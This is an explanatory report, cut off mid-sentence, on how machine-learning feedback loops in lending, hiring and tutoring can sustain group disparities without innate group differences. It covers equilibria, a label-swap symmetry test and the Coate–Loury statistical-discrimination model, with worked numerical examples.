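# Modelling how machine-learning feedback sustains group disparities without assuming innate group differences

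## What a feedback model of group disparity contains

Lenders, employers, universities and courts use machine-learning systems to score people and then act on the scores. Demographic groups often fare differently under these decisions. For example, one group may receive loans less often than another, or repay them less often. A feedback model of group disparity describes mathematically how such a gap changes over time when the decisions alter the people who face them or the data the system learns from. Researchers build these models using dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of quantities that change under fixed rules) and the economics of discrimination. One family of models assumes that the groups have no innate differences, and researchers use it to test whether feedback alone could sustain a gap between them.

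### A bank and its applicants

A bank scores every applicant and lends to those whose score exceeds a threshold. It records which borrowers repay and which default, retrains its scoring model on the updated records, and scores the next round of applicants, who have changed partly because of its earlier decisions. This process is a *feedback loop* because the bank's decisions change the people and data that shape its later decisions. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator of this kind. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, and people in a group that is steadily refused gradually stop applying. The bank observes repayment only for the applicants it approved, a limitation known as *selective labels*.

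Any model of such a loop has five parts. The first is the *groups* and their shares of the population. The second is the *state*, meaning the quantities that change over time. In the simplest case the state is each group's *qualification rate*, the share of its members who would repay a loan, but it can also include wealth, application rates or the bank's beliefs. The *decision rule* turns scores into acceptances, usually through a threshold. The *response rule* determines the next round's state from the current state and decisions. The *data rule* determines which outcomes the system observes and how it relearns from them. Models differ a good deal in their data rules. Palit and colleagues hide the outcomes of rejected applicants, whereas *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) lets the bank learn the true relation between score and repayment before it sets each new threshold.

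Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, provide a simple response rule. Let ρ be the probability that a borrower repays. If repayment adds c₊ points to the borrower's credit score and default changes it by a negative amount c₋, the expected change is

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ).

In an invented example, a borrower's score rises by 50 points after repayment and falls by 100 after default, so the expected change is zero at ρ = 2/3. If the bank earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default, it breaks even at ρ = 0.9. A profit-seeking bank therefore turns away people between 2/3 and 0.9, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. Below 2/3, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score, which is why a fairness rule that makes the bank lend more can backfire over time. The scoring rule is deliberately simple, covering a single round and assuming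 that a refusal has no effect on the score of the person refused.

### Equilibrium, stability and tipping points

Once the parts are in place, a modeller wants to know where the state ends up. One variable is enough to show the vocabulary. Let s be a group's qualification rate, a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that the rate in the next round is

s′ = s + s(1 − s)(s − 0.4).

This rule is an illustration and does not describe any real population. One could read it to mean that the share of qualified people rises where it is already high and falls where it is low.

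An *equilibrium* is a state that no longer changes. Here that means s(1 − s)(s − 0.4) = 0, so the equilibria are 0, 0.4 and 1. A group that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.525, then to about 0.556, and continues towards 1. A group that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.279, then to about 0.255, and continues towards 0. An equilibrium is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small push, as it does at 0 and 1. The equilibrium at 0.4 is unstable and is a *tipping point* between the starting states that lead to 1 and those that lead to 0.

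Near an equilibrium, each round multiplies a small displacement by the slope of the rule at that point. The displacement dies out if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if the slope is outside that range. The slopes here are 0.6 at s = 0, 1.24 at s = 0.4 and 0.4 at s = 1, so small displacements grow only at s = 0.4.

Two groups, A and B, now follow the same rule and differ only in where they start, A at 0.5 and B at 0.3. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.246 after one round and about 0.30 after two, and it approaches 1. This is a *symmetric model* because swapping the labels A and B would leave the rule unchanged.

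Engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a disturbance and negative when it dampens one. Because other writers use the same words for desirable and undesirable effects, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, prefer to ask whether a system reaches a stable state and whether that state is good. Positive feedback can have limits. In the example, it amplifies differences around 0.4, but the factor s(1 − s) stops the movement at 0 and 1. A stable equilibrium can also be a bad one, as it is for group B, which settles where nobody qualifies.

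### Two fairness criteria, and what a snapshot leaves out

Much of the work on fair machine learning judges a system by comparing its decisions across groups at one moment. *Demographic parity* requires the bank to accept both groups at the same rate:

Pr(accept | A) = Pr(accept | B).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced *equalized odds*, a criterion that compares acceptance rates among people with the same true outcome. Among people who would repay, the bank must accept the same share in A as in B, and the same must hold among people who would default.

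Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. Suppose that half of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and that in both groups the bank accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Equalized odds holds, but the overall acceptance rates are 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% for A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% for B, so demographic parity fails. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows, whenever repayment rates differ. In this example, a perfect predictor would accept exactly 50% of A and 30% of B.

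Neither criterion contains information about the next round. The figures just given are consistent with the tipping-point rule above, under which the gap in qualification widens from 0.2 to 0.246. They are equally consistent with a different response rule, s′ = s + 0.2(0.6 − s), under which both groups drift towards 0.6. The rates then move to 0.52 and 0.36, so the gap shrinks to 0.16, and it continues to shrink by a fifth every round. An auditor who measured acceptance and repayment only in the first round could not tell which rule applied. Raab and Liu therefore add a notion of *long-term fairness*, under which the gap in the underlying quantity, here the qualification rate, should disappear over time.

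More data of the usual kind would not help much. Palit and colleagues point out that public credit datasets record applicants under one fixed acceptance rule, with no repeated dealings, so modellers cannot learn from them how people respond when the rule changes. A bank could measure the response through live experiments, but it would have to try rules that it expects to harm some applicants, so researchers use models and simulations instead.

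The ranking of policies can change as the population changes. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies that put different weights on fairness, first on the existing population and then on the population each policy would produce. It uses US credit-score data from the company FICO and counts only the costs of loans actually made. On the static data, no policy could be replaced by another that did better on one goal without doing worse on the other. After deployment, some policies that put little weight on fairness did worse than a fairer policy on at least one of the two goals and better on neither. The credit scores are real, but the modellers' equations determine how they respond to lending, so the result shows that such a change in ranking is possible but doesn't measure any actual market.

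### Five places where a decision can re-enter

"Feedback" covers several mechanisms that behave differently, so a modeller has to decide which to include. Pagan and colleagues sort them by which of five parts of the decision process the decision alters. In their scheme, a person arrives from the population with certain real attributes. The system receives measurements of those attributes, predicts an outcome and makes a decision. The outcome occurs later and may be added to the training data.

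| Feedback loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Non-native speakers, poorly served by a voice assistant, stop using it |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score and a default lowers it |
| ML model | The data used for retraining | A lender learns about repayment only from people it accepted |
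| Outcome | The result the system tries to predict | A high interest rate, charged because default seems likely, makes default likelier |

Of the five parts of a model, the data rule contains the ML model loop and the response rule contains the other four loops. The individual and feature loops are the easiest to confuse. A student who responds to a published admission rule by learning the subject changes a real attribute (the individual loop), while one who drills for the entrance test changes only the measurement (the feature loop). Pagan and colleagues call both reactions adversarial, meaning that people adapt strategically to the rule, not that they act with malice.

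The classification has held up reasonably well. In the published version, which Baumann (2025) reprints in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the team checked it against 27 papers and could classify every example. Lending can contain all five loops at once. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, still use the scheme, and they also distinguish self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones. Lending is self-fulfilling when the interest rate set in response to a predicted default causes that default. An example of a self-negating loop is a hospital predicting a patient's readmission and therefore arranging follow-up care that prevents it.

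Not all of the loops widen gaps. Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately on a platform that recommends a single item to 1,000 users from two groups. In the feature loop, both groups had the same average interest in the item, but the platform initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error vanished as clicks accumulated. In the ML model loop, the prediction error also faded for both groups, but far more slowly for the second, because the platform rarely showed its members the item and so rarely learned from them.

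The sampling loop produced the starkest result. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the second group had fallen from 504 members to 89. In this run, though, the researchers had set the average interest of the first group at 0.7 and that of the second at 0.3. The run is suitable for demonstrating how a loop works, but it does not fully explain why one group nearly disappears, because the assumed difference in interest is part of the cause.

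### Explaining a gap without assuming it

Raab and Liu posed this difficulty as a research problem in 2021. They argued that earlier work had not yet plausibly explained, "without assuming a setting that is structurally imbalanced between groups", how a gap persists when the decision-maker applies one rule to everyone. They asked for models with no *inherent difference*, meaning no permanent difference between the groups in the rules or parameters. Groups may start from unequal positions, but the modeller must then explain why the inequality lasts when it could have faded. Raab and Liu explain it with a model in which people copy successful peers within their own group.

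Modellers assume this kind of symmetry between groups to isolate the effect of feedback. They can do so without denying that real groups face different schools, neighbourhoods and labour markets. If a gap still persists in the model, feedback is enough to sustain one.

One reason not to give each group its own parameter, although that would be easier, is that a modeller cannot explain a difference by assuming it. If the second response rule above is changed so that each group drifts towards its own ceiling, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the gap approaches 0.2 wherever the groups begin. Even if both start at 0.5, their rates are 0.52 and 0.48 after one round. The gap comes from the ceilings the modeller chose, not from the bank's decisions.

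The other reason is that the two models lead to different advice. Suppose a training programme raises group B's rate to 0.6 and then ends. In the model with separate ceilings, the rate falls to 0.56, then to 0.528, and eventually returns to 0.4. An analyst who trusts this model will conclude that only a permanent programme can close the gap, and may well recommend accepting the gap because that is cheaper. Under the tipping-point rule, the same analyst would conclude that a temporary programme is enough, because raising B's rate from 0.3 to 0.45 takes it past 0.4, after which it keeps rising without further help. The recommendation to accept the gap therefore depends on the analyst's assumption that the two groups have different ceilings.

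The long debate over whether accuracy and fairness must conflict involves a similar choice. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, some researchers attribute the conflict to differences in qualifications between groups, and others to training labels biased against the disadvantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues also attribute it to the practice of evaluating policies on a static population. A model that assumes a difference in qualifications from the start cannot help decide between these explanations.

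## Decide what the groups must have in common

To explain a gap between groups without assuming it, a modeller has to check every part of the model for differences between them, not only the starting qualification rates. Reliable borrowers in one group might have lower scores than reliable borrowers in the other, for example, or might have found it harder to become reliable. Differences like these can produce a gap even without feedback.

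### Where a difference can enter

A modeller can classify each difference between the groups by whether the model's own rules could remove it. A gap in starting qualification rates is a historical condition, because those rates change every round and the gap could close. A response rule that makes one group improve more slowly applies unchanged in every round, so it is an inherent difference. How to classify other differences depends on what the modeller takes them to represent.

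| Where the groups can differ | Example in lending | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting qualification rate | In the first round, 50% of A and 30% of B would repay | Historical condition |
| The system's initial data or beliefs | The bank's old records understate how often B repays | Historical condition, if new data can correct them |
| Response rule | After the same decision, members of B are less likely to become qualified | Inherent difference |
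| Cost of qualifying | Members of B pay more for the same training | Inherent difference if the cost never changes |
| Scores given qualification | Reliable borrowers in B have lower scores than reliable borrowers in A | Judgement call |
| Accuracy of measurement | The bank fails to record some of B's repayments | Judgement call |
| Group size | B makes up a fifth of the applicants | Judgement call |
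| Social ties | Members of B know fewer people who have had a loan | Judgement call |

If a model lets the cost of qualifying differ between groups, it can produce a disparity without any feedback. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) studies people who become qualified when the expected reward exceeds their cost. Suppose the reward is worth 0.8, the assessment makes no errors, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 2 in group B. Then 80% of A and 40% of B qualify, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

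Liu, Wilson and colleagues mostly give the groups equal costs. They consider unequal costs as a variant because low-income families, for instance, may have to borrow for tuition at high interest. A modeller could let these costs change with the families' circumstances. In an invented example, the highest cost in a group is 2 − s, where s is the group's current qualification rate, assuming that people in better-off groups borrow more cheaply. The next rate is then 0.8/(2 − s). The groups' rates move from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.67 and 0.50, then to 0.60 and 0.53, and both approach 0.55. The earlier gap therefore depended entirely on holding the costs fixed.

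Researchers disagree about whether equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in every group. Raab and Liu assume that they do, for both qualified and unqualified people. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, let the distributions differ and cite cultural backgrounds and physiological differences. Liu, Wilson and colleagues give reasons that have more to do with how the evidence is produced: writers of recommendation letters describe competent men and women differently, and affluent students can afford different extracurricular activities. A difference that comes from letter writers is a measurement error that the writers could correct, but if the modeller holds it fixed permanently, it has the same effect in the equations as an innate difference.

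The same ambiguity affects the response rule. For each group, Zhang and colleagues specify the probability that a person will be qualified in the next round, given whether they are qualified now and the decision they just received. This probability reflects people's willingness to make an effort, the burden of that effort and the strength of community support. If it is lower for group B, a reader cannot tell whether the modeller has assumed that the group's members are less willing or that their neighbourhood is poorer.

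A model can include social ties without introducing an asymmetry between groups. In *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) let decisions influence each group only through that group's own acceptance rates, reasoning that influence across groups is arguably weaker. This assumption treats both groups alike. The model would be asymmetric if members of one group had fewer contacts to learn from.

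### The label-swap test

Checking parameters one by one is slow, and it is easy to miss something. A single test covers the whole model. Write x for the state, including each group's qualification rate and whatever the system believes or has recorded about each group. Let F be the rule that turns today's state into tomorrow's, and let σ be the operation that exchanges the two groups' entries. The model is symmetric if

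F(σx) = σF(x) for every state x.

In words, swapping the groups in today's state must swap them in tomorrow's and change nothing else.

The tipping-point rule from the previous section, s′ = s + s(1 − s)(s − 0.4), passes the symmetry test because swapping the groups' starting rates swaps their updated rates. If A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.3, they move to 0.525 and 0.279. If A starts at 0.3 and B at 0.5, they move to 0.279 and 0.525. The rule with separate ceilings, under which each group moves a fifth of the way towards 0.6 (for A) or 0.4 (for B), fails the test. It takes 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.52 and 0.32, but it takes 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.36 and 0.48 instead of the 0.32 and 0.52 that symmetry requires.

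A deterministic symmetric model that starts with equal groups keeps them equal:

1. If the groups are equal today, then σx = x.
2. Therefore σF(x) = F(σx) = F(x), so the groups are equal tomorrow and, by the same argument, in every later round.

A gap therefore needs an unequal starting state, an element of chance or an asymmetry in the rules. The starting state includes beliefs and data, so if half of each group would repay but the bank initially believes that only 30% of B would, σx differs from x and the proof does not apply. The proof also does not establish stability. Groups that are exactly equal stay equal, but a tiny difference between them may grow.

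Only quantities that the model's own rules can change should count as part of the state. Otherwise, one could make any model pass by relabelling its asymmetries as state variables. For example, the ceilings of 0.6 and 0.4 could be called state variables even though they never change, and σ would then swap them along with the rates.

This restriction is hard to apply to group size, because size is usually fixed but a difference in size doesn't imply that the members differ. The practical solution is to run the test with groups of equal size, then examine separately what happens when the sizes differ.

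In the model of Mouzannar and colleagues, group size affects which fairness policy is best for the institution. The institution can see who is qualified. Suppose it gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts, loses 1 from each unqualified one, and must satisfy demographic parity. Group A makes up 70% of the population and has a qualification rate of 0.6, while B's rate is 0.4. The best policy is to accept every qualified person and a third of B's unqualified members, which brings both acceptance rates to 60%. If the groups swapped rates but kept their sizes, the best policy would be to accept only qualified people and turn away a third of those in B, which would bring both acceptance rates to 40%.

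Even so, size alone does not create a gap in this model. If the rates start out equal, demographic parity requires nothing extra and both groups receive the same treatment. The same holds in Raab and Liu's model, where a bank sets one threshold based on the qualification rate of the whole population. The larger group has more weight in that rate, but both groups face the same threshold. Unequal size creates a gap between otherwise equal groups only if it changes how the system measures or treats them, for instance because the system has less data on the smaller group.

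### Eight models compared

The table below applies the test, with equal group sizes, to seven models of selection and one of tutoring. Two of the selection models have not appeared earlier in this report. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) tracks how lending changes each group's average probability of repayment. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a lender that selects borrowers over many rounds and must limit the gap between the groups' average scores. The tutoring model comes from *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026).

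| Model | What differs between the groups | What the groups share | Label-swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dean and colleagues | Score distribution, size | Chance of success and expected score change at a given score | Passes, except where the bank underestimates one group's ability to repay |
| Mouzannar and colleagues | Starting qualification rate, size | Response to acceptance rates | Passes |
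| Williams and Kolter | Starting average repayment probability | Shape of the distribution, effects of loans and refusals | Passes, except where the lender's estimates are worse for one group |
| Liu, Wilson and colleagues | Starting rate, size, features given qualification; costs in one variant | Reward, and otherwise costs | Depends on the case (see below) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Starting rate, size, features given qualification, response rule | The institution's gains and losses | Fails, unless the modeller sets features and response rule equal |
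| Raab and Liu | Starting rate, size | Scores given qualification, payoffs, imitation rule | Passes |
| Jabbari and Wang | Starting score distribution, size | Chance of success and score changes at a given score | Passes |
| Kamalov and colleagues | Accuracy of grading, size | Distributions of starting ability and learning speed | Fails |

Williams and Kolter give an example in which an unequal start is enough to produce a lasting gap. Both groups follow the same dynamics, and a lender that plans ahead uses the same method to set a separate threshold for each. With their chosen parameters, a group that starts with an average repayment probability of at least 0.76 ends at 0.976, and a group that starts lower ends at 0.617. When Williams and Kolter applied their model to US credit data on Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, they had to impose some of this similarity between the groups.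 The model requires both groups' distributions to have the same shape parameter, so they used the average of the two fitted values.

Jabbari and Wang assume "without loss of generality" that group A has the higher average score. This means that the other case would work out the same way with the names exchanged, which is true in a symmetric model. Zhang and colleagues could not claim this for their general model, because it gives each group label its own response rule. They defend the extra generality by arguing that real groups may well respond differently to the same decision, and they criticise earlier work for ruling this out. Their choice is reasonable for predicting what a fairness policy would do in a particular population, but it is less useful for finding out whether feedback alone can sustain a gap.

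Liu, Wilson and colleagues analyse two cases with different kinds of asymmetry. In the first, each person has a single score, and the score that separates qualified from unqualified people is higher in one group than in the other. This case fails the test. In the second, each person has several features, and a different combination of features identifies the qualified people in each group. Swapping both the groups and the roles of the features leaves the equations unchanged, so the rule that determines future qualification rates from current ones passes the test.

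Yet the groups in the second case are not alike, because no single decision rule judges both correctly. If the groups are equally large and the institution gains more from a qualified person than it loses from an unqualified one, it adopts the best rule for whichever group has more qualified members. With a reward of 0.8, costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an angle of 45 degrees between the two groups' best rules, the qualified share settles at 80% in the favoured group and 40% in the other. Either group can be the favoured one. If one rule suited both, both would reach 80%. The gap thus depends on a permanent difference between the groups, even though that difference favours neither in advance. To attribute a gap to feedback alone, a modeller should also require the groups to have identical parameters, as Mouzannar and colleagues and Raab and Liu do for everything except group size.

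Tie-breaking is a smaller problem in the same model. When the two groups' qualification rates are exactly equal, the institution has no reason to prefer one group's best rule to the other's, or to any rule in between. Liu, Wilson and colleagues assume that a fixed convention breaks such ties. A convention that always chose the first group's rule would put that group ahead from an equal start, and a reader who checked only the parameters would miss this.

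Kamalov and colleagues' tutoring simulation starts with equal groups and produces a gap. Its 10,000 learners have starting abilities and learning speeds drawn from the same distributions in both groups. One group, a fifth of the learners, represents students with non-standard linguistic markers, such as non-native speakers. In the baseline, the grader marks 5% of this group's correct answers as wrong. These errors lower the tutor's estimate of the students' ability, so it sets easier questions, from which they learn less. The 5% figure comes from a test in which three open-weight language models graded matched pairs of answers, and is the difference between groups for the most affected model.

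A simplified version of the model shows how small errors can have large effects. A learner of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability S(θ − β), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the grader rejects a fraction ε of correct answers, the tutor observes a success rate of (1 − ε)S(θ − β). It adjusts the difficulty until this rate equals a target p. Learners improve only if the difficulty is within a distance ω of their ability, and otherwise they slowly forget. They stop improving once ε reaches

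ε* = 1 − p/S(ω).

With ω = 0.12, as in the simulation, and a target of 50%, the critical error rate is about 5.7%. At an error rate of 5%, the tutor sets questions 0.105 below the learner's ability, which is close enough to prevent a decline. At 6%, the distance is 0.128 and the learner's ability begins to decline. The critical rate is sensitive to the target. Kamalov and colleagues expect it to be in the low double digits, which would imply a target of roughly 47%.

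Feedback alone does not explain this gap, because the grader's bias is a permanent asymmetry. The simulation does achieve the separate aim of explaining the gap without any innate difference between the learners. Kamalov and colleagues stress that they make the groups equal in ability to isolate the grader's effect and do not claim that real cohorts are equal. In a further analysis, they give the groups different abilities or learning speeds and subtract the gap that would have arisen with an error-free grader.

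### What a group is

So far we have taken the labels A and B as given. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that researchers cannot treat social categories this way, because a category such as sex partly consists of the conditions that models describe as its effects. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants were admitted. Within departments, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, but they applied more often to competitive departments. Causal models of the case contain one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. Researchers who use these models assume that they can change either arrow without changing the rest of the model, a property called *modularity*.

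Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that men's greater tendency to apply to mathematics is part of what sex means as a social status, not simply an effect of sex. Papal infallibility is part of what Catholicism is in much the same way. An individual can reject the doctrine and remain a Catholic, but if the Church abandoned it, being a Catholic would mean something different. They contrast sex and Catholicism with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected applicants because of their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but the decision would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, because earlobes have no social significance.

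Their criticism is of causal diagrams, and a feedback model avoids part of it because it does not require anyone to imagine what would have happened to a particular woman had she been a man. In a symmetric model, the group label has no effect of its own. Any disadvantage group B has comes from its state, which consists of its qualification rate, its wealth and the bank's beliefs about it.

The difficulty returns if the model's state leaves something out. Suppose a modeller raises B's qualification rate to match A's but has no equation for how lenders regard B. The modeller has then assumed modularity, because lenders in the model keep treating B as before even though the circumstances that shaped their view have changed. Testing the equations can't settle whether a short list of quantities can capture a group's social position, because that is a question about society.

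*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) avoids much of the theory by treating a social category as a partition, a division of people into sets whose members need not share any attribute. In its example, a hiring committee finds a gender imbalance among its applicants and must decide at which career fairs to set up a booth. The committee needs to know how many people of each gender would apply after each fair, which it can consider without treating gender as a cause of anything.

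A partition of the population is enough to measure a gap, but if the response rule has people react to what happens to members of their own group, they must also know which group is theirs and pay attention to it. Raab and Liu therefore define groups as communities that exchange little information with one another. These communities may or may not match race or sex.

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, point out that group membership can change. They describe race as a status that institutions and other people assign based on appearance, ancestry, class and other factors. The US census counted "mulatto" as a category in some decades and dropped it for good in 1930, and since 2000 it has let people mark more than one race. Race data also depend on who recorded them. A well-known analysis of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, found more false positives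 among Black defendants, using race as recorded by a county sheriff's office.

According to Benthall and Haynes, these assignments form a feedback loop of their own. People's racial labels affect where they live and whom they meet, the resulting segregation exposes them to unequal opportunities, and the unequal outcomes reinforce the racial categories. They cite a finding that Hungarians of mixed descent are more likely to identify as Roma when in economic hardship. They also report a similar claim that racial classification in the United States shifts after events such as imprisonment, though critics attribute these shifts to measurement error.

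If outcomes influence group labels, a gap can appear without any change in the people. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 members, of whom 50 are qualified, and officials reclassify ten unqualified members of A as members of B. The qualification rate is now 50/90, or 56%, in A and 50/110, or 45%, in B. This rule fails the label-swap test because it moves unqualified people in only one direction. A rule that moved them to whichever group currently had the lower qualification rate would pass. It would leave equal groups unchanged but widen any existing gap.

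Benthall and Haynes propose to replace racial labels with groups that an algorithm infers from patterns of segregation. A common measure of segregation is the dissimilarity index,

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals. If there are two neighbourhoods, and 80% of white residents live in the first and 80% of Black residents in the second, D is 0.6. Benthall and Haynes object that one cannot compute the index without first assigning everyone a race. They would instead look for clusters of people who differ in appearance, class or ancestry and live apart.

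Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, call it "a grave error" to replace existing racial categories with inferred ones, and they note that the proposal to do so focuses on spatial segregation. Which grouping suits a feedback model depends on the mechanism. If lenders discriminate by race, the model should use the lenders' categories. If people learn from their neighbours, it should use the communities in which they learn, and D roughly measures how far those communities coincide with the lenders' categories.

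### Where the unequal start comes from

A sceptic may object that an unequal start only moves the unexplained difference into the past. If group B begins at 0.3 and group A at 0.5, something must have caused that gap, and it could have been an innate difference. The two-line proof strengthens this objection, because groups that started equal and followed a deterministic symmetric process would still be equal. So there must have been an asymmetry or an accident at some point.

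Unequal treatment by others would be enough to produce the asymmetry, even if the groups had no innate differences. Benthall and Haynes describe a long record of such treatment in the United States. The Naturalization Act of 1790 limited naturalisation to free white immigrants, and Congress did not lift the racial restrictions on Asian naturalisation until 1952. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*.

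A modeller can represent such a period with a temporary rule that fails the label-swap test. Under the tipping-point rule, for example, both groups might start at 0.5 while a discriminatory law lowers B's rate by an additional 0.05 each round. B's rate falls to 0.475, 0.444, 0.404 and 0.356. If the legislature repeals the law after the third round, B's rate is still just above the tipping point of 0.4 and recovers. If repeal comes one round later, B's rate keeps falling, even though the rules now treat both groups identically.

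The objection also doesn't account for how easily a past difference can fade when both groups move towards the same rate. Anyone who attributes a present gap to past conditions, innate or not, still has to explain what preserved it.

A symmetric model can show that a lasting gap does not require innate differences, but it cannot rule them out. Such a model can also wrongly confine to the past a form of unequal treatment that still goes on. Benthall and Haynes cite research by Chetty and colleagues on social mobility in the United States, which found that Black children had lower rates of upward mobility than white children even when they grew up on the same block, attended the same school and came from two-parent families with comparable income, education and wealth. Differences between Black and white men accounted for the entire gap.

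A symmetric model whose only state variable is family wealth gives equally wealthy families the same prospects, so it cannot reproduce a gap between groups at the same level of wealth. The modeller would have to add another state variable, such as employers' beliefs about each group, or accept that some rule still treats the groups differently.

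## Model people who invest when they expect a reward

An employer who expects few members of a group to be qualified can cause that outcome. If the group's members expect the employer to turn them down, few will pay for training, and the employer will then find few of them qualified. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*. The employer does not dislike the group and uses membership only to make better guesses about individuals. The theory assumes that a person becomes qualified if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

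Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed the model that later researchers adapted to machine learning. An earlier theory, proposed by Edmund Phelps in 1972, assumed that tests measure minority workers less accurately. A year later, Kenneth Arrow showed that group disparities can arise without this difference in accuracy if workers choose whether to acquire skills. Coate and Loury follow Arrow. In their basic model, both groups have the same distribution of costs for acquiring skills, take the same test and earn the same pay in the same job. Employers can treat the groups differently only when assigning workers to the better of two jobs.

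### From a belief to a threshold and back

Workers decide whether to invest before they meet an employer. The employer then sees a worker's group and test score, but not whether the worker is qualified. Let p be the share of the group that the employer believes to be qualified. Assigning a worker to the better job gains the employer g if the worker is qualified and loses ℓ if not. By Bayes' rule, the assignment is worthwhile on average at a score x if

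f_q(x)/f_u(x) ≥ (ℓ/g) × (1 − p)/p,

where f_q(x) and f_u(x) measure how common the score is among qualified and unqualified workers. Coate and Loury assume that the left-hand side never falls as the score rises, so the employer's best policy is a threshold. A more pessimistic belief makes the right-hand side larger and the threshold higher.

The threshold determines what an investment is worth. Let F_q(x) and F_u(x) be the shares of qualified and unqualified workers who score below x, and let w be the value of the better job to a worker. Becoming qualified raises the chance of getting the job by F_u(x) − F_q(x), so the return is

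R(x) = w[F_u(x) − F_q(x)].

This return is highest at an intermediate threshold. If the employer accepts almost everyone, people can get the job without investing, and if it accepts almost no one, investing does not help.

Finally, the return determines how many people invest. If G(c) is the share of the group whose cost is at most c, the share that becomes qualified is G(R(x)). A belief is in equilibrium if it produces exactly the share it assumes:

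p = G(R(x(p))).

The equation is the same for both groups, and employers' belief about each group must satisfy it separately. If it has more than one solution, employers can believe that a larger share of A than of B is qualified, and their experience will confirm their belief about each group. Coate and Loury call the lower belief, about B, a negative stereotype. It is accurate about how many members of B are qualified, but anyone who attributes the difference to B's inherent limits is mistaken.

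Everyone would be better off if B moved to the higher equilibrium, since its workers would get the better job more often and employers would have more qualified people to choose from. But no single employer can cause this move. Workers in the model do not know which employer they will meet, so one employer's lower threshold barely changes their incentive to invest. By contrast, a lone firm that dealt with the same workers throughout could test its belief by trying different promotion standards.

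A scoring model can replace the employer in this loop if group membership is one of its inputs. It learns from the records that fewer members of B are qualified and in effect sets a higher score threshold for them. An auditor would find its predictions accurate, because the error is in treating the group's qualification rate as independent of the threshold.

### An example with three equilibria

Suppose that test scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and with a mean of +1 for qualified workers and −1 for unqualified ones. The ratio f_q(x)/f_u(x) is then exp(2x). If a bad assignment costs the employer four times what a good one earns, the threshold solves

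exp(2x) = 4(1 − p)/p.

The better job is worth 1 to a worker. In both groups, the cost of becoming qualified is normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. These numbers are invented. With them and a table of the normal distribution, one can calculate what any belief leads to at each step of the loop.

| Believed qualification rate | Threshold | Return to investing | Share that invests |
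|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.79 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.167 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.998 |
| 0.946 | −0.74 | 0.56 | 0.946 |
| 0.99 | −1.60 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The belief matches the resulting qualification rate at about 0.17 and 0.95. A third equilibrium is very close to 0, where the threshold is so high that only people with a negative cost, about 3 in 100,000, would invest. Two groups with identical costs and tests can therefore have qualification rates of about 95% and 0%.

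Coate and Loury give a sufficient condition for at least two equilibria above zero. At some threshold, the share of people who invest must exceed the share the employer must believe are qualified to choose that threshold. A threshold of 0 meets this condition here, because the employer chooses it when it believes 80% are qualified, and 99.8% then invest. The condition is easier to meet if the job is worth more to workers or if the employer loses less from bad assignments.

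The return falls again at high beliefs, as the last row of the table shows. An employer who thinks 99% of a group is qualified accepts most of its unqualified members too, so few people find the training worth its cost.

### How fast beliefs and people adjust

An equilibrium says nothing about how a group would get there. Suppose that a fifth of each group retires every round, newcomers decide whether to invest given the current threshold, and the employer always knows the group's actual rate. If T(p) is the share in the last column of the table, the next rate is

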